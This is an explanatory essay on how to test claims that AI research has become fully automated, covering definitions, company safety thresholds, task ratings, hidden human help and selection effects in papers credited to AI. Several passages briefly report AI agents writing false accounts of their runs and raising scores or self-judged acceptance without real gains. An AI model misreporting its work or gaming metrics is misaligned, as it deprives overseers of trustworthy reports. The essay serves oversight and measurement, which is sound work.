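# Verifying the claim that AI research has become fully automated

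## What it would mean for AI research to be fully automated

AI research and development means improving AI systems by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and judging the results. For most of the field's history, people directed every step. In the past few years, the companies that build the most capable models have given those models a growing share of the work, and some intend to give them much more. Full automation would mean that, over a stated period and scope, AI systems did all of the work and the result did not depend on any human contribution.

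In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", since it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good in its report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. It says that some observers see the beginnings of Good's loop in the way researchers now use AI, while others see AI as a better tool, much as the spreadsheet was a better tool than paper.

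A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. To fix a broken program, it reads the code, runs it, edits it, and runs it again, and it may start other agents to help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the well-known benchmark SWE-bench, the tasks are real bug reports from open-source software, and a model succeeds if its change to the code passes the project's own tests. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

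Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some companies use the phrase for any contribution by AI to a better model, and others only for the case where AI works with full autonomy, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is not new. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The claim that AI research is fully automated concerns who does the work in a single round of improvement, not whether the rounds repeat or speed up.

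### How a frontier model is made

AI research starts with ideas. A researcher may suspect that a new technique will improve performance, want to know why a model behaves oddly, or wonder how it would do on a new test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes both generating and ranking ideas in this stage. Ranking matters because the ideas draw on the same limited compute. Researchers call the skill "taste", a sense of which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. AI systems already have some of this skill. In a 2025 experiment cited in the paper, they predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

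To test an idea, someone then has to decide what to change, what to hold fixed and what to measure, and write the code. The first experiment is usually on a small model because that costs less. AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes engineers who direct Claude, the company's model, and review the code it writes, but type little themselves.

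Experiments and training runs need data. Engineers collect text and other material, filter out the bad or dangerous parts, and generate artificial examples where real ones are scarce. People choose the sources and set the standard of quality. They also used to make many of the individual judgements, but companies now use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could build by hand.

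Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, which gives it broad knowledge but does little to make it respond as people want. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. The model learns from worked examples and through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. People choose the model's size, data mixture and training schedule, and decide what counts as a good answer. This two-part division is a simplification. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks in AI R&D, rejects it as a way of organising them, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur in every stage.

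AI research also requires keeping the machines running. Large jobs run on many computers, hardware fails, software upgrades break things, and training can go wrong in unexpected ways. Chan and colleagues say that monitoring large training runs relies on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions. They found little data on how well AI does this, though there are striking individual cases. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

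Once the results are in, researchers have to work out whether the change helped or whether the apparent gain came from noise, a bug or a quirk of the test. They also interpret surprising results and use them to develop new ideas. When a change works on a small model, someone must decide whether to use far more compute to try it in a large one, where it may fail. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

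The remaining human work is therefore unevenly spread. Toner and colleagues sort the tasks by the two main jobs at frontier companies. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and monitor experiments, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute. AI has progressed fastest on the engineers' tasks. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them when it has to choose the goal.

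Companies also do work outside this core to make research possible, such as raising money, hiring, and buying hardware. A claim of full automation could exclude this work and still be interesting, but whoever makes the claim would have to state the exclusion.

### Faster, mostly automated, fully automated

In public discussion, people often conflate the claims that AI speeds up researchers, that AI does most of the research, and that AI does all of it. These claims need different evidence, and the first two can both be true without the third being true.

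If a project takes 100 days of work, one task after another, and AI does 90 days' worth in a single day, the project takes 11 days and research goes about nine times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the ten human days would remain, so the speedup could never exceed tenfold. By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. Increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. The limit set by human labour disappears only at 100%, and the supply of compute then becomes the limit. This is why the last few per cent get so much attention, and why "almost fully automated" may describe a very different situation from "fully automated".

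Anthropic has already run into the human ceiling. As Claude produced more code, human review of the code became a bottleneck.

AI can also greatly accelerate research while people remain indispensable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before automating all of it. Conversely, a system that carried out every stage of research unaided, but had mediocre ideas or little compute, might advance no faster than a good human team.

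"Most of the work" is a difficult standard to apply because the work changes. Toner and colleagues describe what they call an expanding-pie model, in which AI takes over one activity after another and researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new contribution from them. AI might then do 95% of the tasks on last year's list while people stay as busy as ever with tasks that weren't on it. One likely new task, which Chan and colleagues name, is checking that the AI has designed and run its experiments correctly. That checking counts as a human contribution if the result depends on it.

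Anthropic makes much the same distinction when it describes possible futures. In one, AI development is substantially automated, but people set research directions and judge results. In another, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly do oversight and verification. In June 2026, the company thought its evidence pointed toward the first.

### Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated when the strongest of the three statements might become true. *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter *Import AI*, gave a 60% or higher chance that "no-human-involved AI R&D" would happen by the end of 2028. It defines the phrase as an AI system that could "plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Clark did not expect this in 2026 and, when pressed for a number for 2027, gave 30%.

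Clark thinks the public evidence, much of it benchmark scores, shows that AI can automate vast stretches of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. It was less clear how much AI research it can automate, because AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. But Clark thinks the field needs little of that creativity, because paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. In between, people take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. A fairly uncreative machine could keep doing this, though more slowly than an inventive one. Clark's figure for 2027 is lower because creativity may matter more than this argument assumes. If the end of 2028 passes without automated research, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that humans must invent a way to fix.

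Clark expects a proof of concept first, with a non-frontier model training its successor from end to end within a year or two of the essay. Frontier models are harder because they cost far more and take the work of a great many people.

The forecast is usefully bold, but its wording is unclear in two ways. First, it could be about an ability or an event. A company might have a system that *could* build its successor but keep people in charge for safety. The forecast would then arguably have come true even though nobody had automated the research. Second, it is unclear what the system has to do. Toward the end of the essay, the milestone becomes a frontier model able to "autonomously train a successor version of itself", but training is only part of the work. A model that follows a recipe devised by people may not need any new ideas. This problem applies especially to the small-scale proof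 of concept, which could show that every engineering step runs unattended without showing whether AI can find the improvements that a better frontier model requires.

No leading company says it has fully automated AI research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) reports would set its own research questions but still work under human supervision. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Claude leads about a quarter of model research and development at Anthropic, under human supervision and without complete autonomy.

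### Who needs a reliable answer

AI companies are among those who need to know whether their models can automate AI research, because their own safety rules depend on it. Toner and colleagues note that several companies treat this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A company that wrongly concludes its models don't yet have it will continue with weaker safeguards than it promised.

The worry behind such rules is that people would understand less of what was happening and have less time to react. Clark illustrates this worry with a calculation about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and its errors compound each time a model builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation holds only if nobody corrects the errors along the way. That assumption is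 pessimistic while people still take part in the research, but much more plausible once they don't.

Chan and colleagues list decisions that governments face: what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop feared a strategic surprise, in which research accelerated enormously inside a company and outsiders noticed only when the resulting systems were deployed outside it. False alarms would also do harm if they led to hasty restrictions. If governments or companies agreed to pause, each would need to know that the others had really stopped, and Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

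The prospect of automated AI research is much of what investors are paying for. In *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü Qian (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief strategist, Jasjeet Sekhon, sees self-improvement becoming the core investment case for spending on AI infrastructure, which present revenue does not yet justify. Start-ups raise money on the same prospect; one of them, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million when Clark wrote. Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its account of self-improvement while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. These financial interests don't make the companies' statements false, but they do give the companies a reason to prefer some statements to others.

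Finally, forecasters need something to forecast. Epoch AI complains that they extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, because direct evidence about the automation of research has been scarce. Much of the existing evidence comes from companies that release it voluntarily and, as Toner and colleagues put it, patchily. Outsiders with privileged access can't publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

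## Turning the claim into criteria that can be tested

After OpenAI announced its automated "research intern", a long-standing goal, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a 43% probability that the announcement met the milestone. The milestone called for an "autonomous" system, but OpenAI's intern works under human direction, and it is unclear how much direction an autonomous system may receive. Most of the doubt comes from this ambiguity, so more facts about the intern would not reduce it much.

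The claim "AI research is fully automated" has the same defect on a larger scale. It is neither true nor false until somebody defines what counts as the research, what counts as human help and what period the claim covers. Without those definitions, two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

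### Could, did and would

Someone who says that AI has automated research may mean that AI systems could do all the work (capability), that they did all of it in a particular case (occurrence), or that progress would continue if people stopped doing research (sufficiency).

Whether fully automated AI research has occurred is a historical question, so the evidence is a record of a single project showing who gave each instruction, who chose among the results, and who repaired the cluster. Benchmark scores are almost irrelevant to this question.

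Capability concerns what AI systems would do if people handed them the work. A company's everyday records can't settle that, because people help with the work. Testing it takes a trial that excludes people, and researchers need to repeat the trial because a single success may be luck, but they seldom do. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that only 22% audited two or more reruns of the full improvement loop. The paper separates claims that the final system is better from claims about the process that made it. A better model at the end of one run supports the first kind of claim, but doesn't show whether the next run would produce another.

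Sufficiency concerns a whole organisation over time. To test it directly, a company would have to withdraw its researchers and watch what happened to progress. No company has an obvious reason to do this, and without such a test, sufficiency can only be estimated.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. AI might be capable of fully automating research, but a company might keep people in charge for safety, a case that Clark's forecast left open. AI might also build one model unaided, using ideas and tools that people left behind, and then run out of ideas. Full automation would then have occurred, but AI would not be sufficient for continued progress. Or AI left alone might make slow progress while doing half the tasks badly. Progress would then continue without people, although AI could not do the work to anywhere near the usual standard.

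### Removing the researchers

The Planned Obsolescence post uses a thought experiment to make sufficiency precise. If nobody could do the work that people now do in farming, output would fall to zero, because combine harvesters need operators. The post defines *adequacy* as the point at which removing people would no longer reduce output to zero, so machines alone would make at least some progress. *Parity* comes when removing the machines would slow a sector more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would speed it up.

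Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year with staff and AI together, 40 with AI alone and 10 with staff alone. Its AI is adequate, since 40 is more than zero. It is also past parity, since the company would lose 90 units without the AI and only 60 without the staff. These losses add up to 150, more than the company's whole output, because staff and AI make each other more productive, so some of the output depends on both and is counted twice. A company can therefore truthfully say it would lose 90% of its progress without AI, but you can't tell from that figure how much would remain without the staff.

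The post's author sets a higher bar than parity for "full automation of AI R&D". If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would have to fall by less than 25%. The company in the example fails this test because its rate would fall by 60%. The author calls the 25% threshold arbitrary. A company could meet this sufficiency criterion without a single case of full automation having occurred, since its people could still supply almost a quarter of its pace and every model it released could depend on something they did.

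The author thought that AI agents had probably not reached adequacy when the post appeared, and that if left alone, they would get stuck and research would stop within weeks. But the author was unsure, and argued plausibly that the moment may pass unnoticed because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely manage it.

The length of the staff's absence also affects what the experiment tests. A week away mainly tests whether anything breaks, while a year away tests whether AI can find new ideas after it has used up the ones people left.

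### What a testable claim has to specify

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, says that improvement can be recursive without being completely independent of human infrastructure or resources. But anyone who calls the process autonomous has to state how much humans were involved, and where. Doing this for a claim of full automation requires several decisions.

Testing the claim starts with listing the tasks it covers. "AI did the research" might mean that AI wrote the code and ran the experiments while people chose the ideas, and a reader can't tell unless the claimant states which tasks the claim includes and excludes.

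The claim also has to specify what kind of model the AI must develop, because success with a small model is limited evidence that it can develop a frontier successor. A small model may need so little compute to train that the AI can try again after every failure, without committing months of compute to one attempt.

Whatever the product, someone has to establish that it is better, and the AI's own judgment is not enough. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study they cite, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. Anyone making the claim should therefore name a test that was not used to choose the changes. Of the 90 self-improvement studies, 60% reported such a test.

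Whether research counts as fully automated can depend on the start and end dates of the period assessed. An agent that works alone for twenty hours between two instructions counts as fully autonomous if only those hours are assessed. If the period starts after people have picked the method, it leaves out the most important human contribution.

The criteria must also specify which roles people may keep. Under most versions of the claim, people may set the goal, but goals differ in how much research they contain. "Make the next model better at mathematics" leaves nearly every research decision to the AI, while "Find out whether a smaller batch size early in training helps" already supplies the idea. Approving spending is similarly ambiguous. A manager who releases a sum agreed at the start adds nothing to the research, but one who decides which of five proposals gets the compute is ranking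 ideas, which is part of the research. A right to stop the project for safety reasons is easier to allow, provided the claimant reports every use of it.

Human work done outside the company is the easiest for claimants to overlook. Data vendors pay people to write examples and grade answers, and university researchers publish papers that an AI system can read the same day. Counting all past human work as help would make full automation impossible, because the models themselves learned from human writing, but counting no outside work would let a company buy the missing expertise from a vendor and call the project automated. A cut-off date solves most of this problem. Work that existed when the project began does not count as human help, but anything people produce afterwards does if the project uses it. A project therefore fails the test if it buys ten thousand new expert solutions halfway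 through, or if its central idea comes from a paper published in the project's second month.

A company may prefer a looser rule that lets its AI systems use papers by outside researchers, since human researchers read them too, but it has to say so. The rule also changes the thought experiment, because outside researchers would keep publishing if one company fired its technical staff, but not if every human researcher were removed.

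A claim that meets these demands might read: Between 1 March and 31 August, AI systems did every task on a public list to turn model A into model B, a frontier model. People set the target and the total budget before 1 March. They could halt the work for safety but never did. The project used no data or papers that people produced after it began. Model B beats model A on tests that played no part in model B's development. This claim could easily be false, but an outsider with access to the records would know what to check.

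### The person who approves everything

Suppose a researcher has to approve each experiment before it runs, but no longer follows the reasoning behind the proposals and approves them all. Has AI done all the work?

Planned Obsolescence notes that a chess player with an AI teammate can draw against an AI opponent by deferring to the teammate on every move. The player is present but contributes nothing to the result. The same seems true of the researcher, because the same experiments would run in the same order if the company replaced the researcher with a rule that approved everything.

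A hundred approvals out of a hundred could come from someone who reads nothing, or from a careful reader who never met a bad proposal. The approval record can't show how either would have treated a bad one, but an auditor can test whether staff understand what they approve. A person who understands nothing might also reject one proposal in ten on a hunch. Those rejections change the result, so strictly speaking AI did not do all the work, even if rejecting proposals at random would have worked as well. A system that expects a human reader may also avoid proposals that are hard to explain, in which case the reader influences the research even without rejecting anything.

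These complications are a reason to report approvals separately, along with the number of refusals and what happened after each one. Otherwise a company can describe the same approval as human control to reassure people and as a formality to announce full automation.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

A claimant can base the list of tasks on a taxonomy that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The taxonomy is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here. One task in that entry is to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

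Epoch AI's version sorts over sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping the service stable for users. The team drew the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It was especially careful to split tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. Each task then gets a rating.

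| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
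| 5 | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic has since applied this scale to its own research. Full automation depends on the lowest rating on such a scale, so reporting an average can mislead. If 57 of 60 tasks are at level 5 and 3 are at level 4, the average is (57 × 5 + 3 × 4) / 60 = 4.95, or 99% of the maximum, yet full automation is false. The three remaining tasks might be choosing the research direction, deciding which results to believe and deciding what to scale up, with people correcting the AI's course on all of them. Even if people did those three tasks entirely alone, at level 0, the average would still be 4.75.

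Even if every task were rated level 5, some doubt about full automation would remain, because level 5 allows a "little" human involvement. A person might also be carrying the output of one task to the next, which wouldn't appear in any single task's rating.

Epoch AI acknowledges the weaknesses. The ratings are subjective judgements by its own team, and the list is a first attempt that may describe some tasks wrongly and omit others. Even a perfect list would not measure how well AI performs each task. No one knows which tasks AI must take over before progress becomes self-reinforcing. Future AI systems might also improve in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover.

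A related objection is that some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems may have other ways to share findings. If nobody writes the memo any more, no human work remains in that task, even though AI has not automated it. A rule requiring a 5 for every task on the original list would wrongly count this as a failure.

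The objection is right, but claimants could exploit it. In the example above, a company could delete the three awkward tasks as obsolete and report a perfect 5 without improving its AI. Whoever removes a task should therefore have to show that the research continues without anyone doing that task, even under another name. For example, dropping the memo is harmless if later experiments still build on earlier findings, but dropping "decide which results to believe" is harmless only if something else now stops false results from entering the next model.

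### The thresholds in company safety rules

The criteria that the large AI companies use to trigger stricter safeguards appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but the company confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

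| Threshold | Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Capability |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Help to people |
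| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | There is a superhuman research-scientist agent | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speed |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could fully replace all research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Capability, and nearly sufficiency |
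| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Speed |

None of these thresholds requires AI to have ever done all the work. A company could cross all of them with its whole research staff still employed and busy. An AI system could also build a small successor entirely alone, slowly and at great expense, without crossing any of them.

The capability thresholds also differ. Google's "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which are very different requirements. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) takes it to mean a single team. Anthropic's threshold is unambiguous on this point because its models would have to replace "our entire set" of research scientists and engineers. If they could, research would presumably continue without those people, so the condition is close to sufficient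 for full automation. It also requires the AI to do the work well, because AI that kept research going but did it poorly would not be a full substitute. The two thresholds also differ on cost, since a system that did the work at three times the price of the staff would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's.

OpenAI's Critical threshold has the largest gap between its name, "fully automated AI R&D", and its test, which a model can meet through speed alone. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work nine times faster and people do the other 10% at their old pace, all the work gets done 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/9) = 5 times faster. That meets the speed condition even though people still do a tenth of the original work.

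OpenAI has not defined the alternative condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that because AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, OpenAI should specify what more it means. The essay also objects that OpenAI itself decides whether its models have crossed the line. The system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, includes outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks but not of self-improvement. The vagueness matters because OpenAI has promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

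Anthropic defines its speed condition more carefully. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without them. A doubling means two years' progress in one, so if compute and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate makes it 81 times as effective. In its policy, Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. It also considers whether the automation of research, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly explains much of the gain. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

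Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a statement that a model is below the threshold should include the policy version. Google may use its own record of acceleration alongside formal evaluations, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. FutureSearch reports that Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of its thresholds.

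### A ladder of control

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026) takes another approach, ranking systems by what the AI controls. The paper is by 35 Chinese researchers from institutions including ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. At Level 1, the AI carries out improvements that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also decides what experience to learn from next, and at Level 4, it turns feedback from real use into lasting changes. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself. According to 凤凰网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), this includes how later systems search for ideas and evaluate results.

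Level 5, the top of this scale, differs from full automation. The Rundown AI points out that even at this level people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases. The researchers also sorted 491 existing papers by level and put about 29 of them (5.9%) at Level 5. Sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem, so those papers can't all describe systems that do the work of an AI company. A modest program that rewrites its own search procedure can qualify for Level 5.

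The levels describe which decisions belong to the AI, but not how much of the work it does or how well, so they don't test capability, occurrence or sufficiency. An AI that is allowed to redesign the improvement process may not improve it. Researchers can check by giving the old and new procedures the same starting system and budget, and seeing which produces the better successor. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 had made that comparison.

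## Human contributions behind results credited to AI

The claim that AI did a piece of research without human help is hard to support, because a finished paper or model rarely shows what people contributed. People can help at every step of a research run, meaning one attempt at a problem from start to finish. Some of their work leaves a public record, but much of it is recorded only in the developer's own records or not at all.

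### From the choice of problem to the final edit

Someone has to choose the problem. Unless the team explains its choice, outsiders can't tell which other problems it considered or why it expected AI to do well on this one. Forming that expectation takes skill. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematics. They warn that its successes are rare, so a feel for what AI can and can't do may be important for finding them.

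A metric turns a vague aim into a number that a machine can raise by trial and error, and designing a good one may be the hardest part of the research. Papers usually report only the final metric. If people replaced earlier versions because the AI had raised the score without advancing the aim, those versions are recorded only in the project's own files.

People usually give an AI system code that already loads the data and trains a working model, and they may have spent weeks tuning it. Unless they publish this starting code, outsiders can't compare it with the final version to see what the AI added.

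A prompt, like a goal, can already contain the central idea behind a result. If a person rewrote the prompt twenty times after failed attempts, the last version also contains what they learned from those failures. Outsiders can identify this human help only if the developer publishes every prompt, including abandoned drafts and the standing instructions that an agent receives before each task.

While the agent works, people may restart a crashed job, install a missing program or point out that an approach is hopeless. Typed instructions appear in the agent's transcript, and server logs record most changes to files and machines, so an auditor with access could sample them. But if a researcher gets an idea from a colleague over lunch and types it into the next instruction, the transcript won't show the colleague's contribution. The public normally sees neither the transcripts nor the logs,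 and the agent's own account of the run is a poor substitute because agents sometimes write false reports.

Failed runs tend to go unreported because a paper about the successful run need not mention them, though they use compute and so appear in billing records. The choice of which output to publish leaves even less evidence, since a person can read a hundred drafts and pick one without typing anything. An outsider who sees only the published output can't detect that choice.

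Readers can detect human edits by comparing the published text with the AI's raw output, if that output is public. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, report that people wrote the related-work sections of papers credited to an AI system called Carl and edited other sections by hand. They also report that people steered the experiments and made the figures for another system, Zochi. They are competitors, but they rightly warn that it is hard to judge what other help the two systems had, because neither is openly available. Human checking is harder to detect than editing, because a mathematician who spends a week on a proof and finds no mistake leaves it unchanged.

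### Hidden help and uncounted help

Sometimes people hide human work on purpose. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate had raised more than $40 million on the promise that its AI could complete purchases on shopping websites without human help. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines typed in the orders. Customers received the same goods whether AI or a person placed the order, so exposing the workers required evidence beyond the product, such as payroll records.

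When human contributions to research go unreported, the cause is probably more often honest oversight than fraud. An engineer who restarts a machine at midnight may not think of it as research. A team may write "no human intervention" to mean that nobody edited the text, while readers take it to mean that nobody helped at all. People may also play down their own part. Feng and colleagues point out that AI's promoters have an obvious incentive to exaggerate its abilities, and that mathematicians now have one too, because a result credited to AI attracts more attention.

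An outsider who reads only the published result can't tell whether a team deliberately hid human contributions or just kept poor records. Someone independent has to check the original records to detect concealment. Honest teams mainly need a definition of human contribution and a log kept from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct months of small interventions from memory.

### The best of a hundred runs

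Selection is easy to leave out of such a log, because the person who selects adds nothing to the text. Its effect can still be large. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers whose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a person publishes the best one. The expected quality of the best of *n* runs, in standard deviations above the average run, is

E(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

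Here φ(*x*) is the probability density of a run with quality *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that all the other runs are worse. The factor *n* appears because any of the runs could be the best. For 100 runs, the expected best is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the average run scores 50 points and the standard deviation is 10, the published paper's expected score is about 75, which fewer than one run in a hundred would reach. The expected best is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten runs and 3.2 for a thousand, so the first ten runs raise the expected score almost as much as the next 990.

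This assumes that the person recognises the best paper. If the person's judgments have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the expected gain is *r* times as large. A poor judge with *r* = 0.2 gains half a standard deviation, and a good one with *r* = 0.8 gains two. If a program makes the selection, the skill in selecting belongs to the AI system, and the extra runs only add to the cost of running it.

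Picking one run out of 100 carries very little information by comparison, at most log₂(100) or about 6.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two random letters of the alphabet carry more. An auditor who measured human help by how much people typed would find almost none. Choices can also accumulate if each round of runs starts from the last winner, much as dog breeders turned wolves into dachshunds by choosing which animals to breed.

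The number of attempts has to be public because a paper that scores 75 could come from a system that averages 75, or from one that averages 50 and had a hundred attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and that success looks the same as one from a reliable system. The difference matters for full automation because research builds on earlier research. If one result in a hundred is sound and only people can tell which, an AI system working alone would usually build on an unsound one.

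### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and its university partners built The AI Scientist to carry out a machine-learning study from the first idea to the finished paper. One version starts from one or two sample ideas and a human-provided code template that already trains a small model. People had also adjusted the settings in one of these templates to improve performance. A later version writes its own starting code, and the team used it to test whether the system's papers could pass human review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) first reported that test, and Yamada and colleagues give a fuller account.

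The team submitted three papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned.

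The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). One success in three is therefore weak evidence that the system writes papers as good as the workshop's usual ones. The team's own reviewers thought one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the conference's.

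Nobody edited the papers. But people chose which ideas went forward to experiments, which experiments went forward to writing, and which drafts to submit.

| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiments | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

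For the successful paper, these choices carry up to log₂(25 × 8 × 24), or about 12.2 bits. For the pest-detection paper, people also picked several real-world datasets, rewrote the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as agriculture and public health, and then selected the one idea that suited the pest data.

Yamada and colleagues reply that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many others. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find them. If the system had run eight experiments on each of the 25 ideas and written 24 drafts about each experiment, the successful paper would have been one of 4,800. The system has an automated reviewer, but with its usual instructions it rated all three submissions below the bar for a conference. It picked out the successful one only after people had adjusted the instructions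 for a workshop.

Much of the filtering people did was simple enough for a program, such as throwing out drafts with broken citations or missing figures. But they also judged whether an idea was within the system's reach and whether an experiment really tested its hypothesis, and those judgments are part of research. After watching the system work, Yamada and colleagues think it lacks the taste to tell a bug from a discovery. The claim that AI did the whole job without human modification is true of each paper, but people selected and submitted the papers.

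### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

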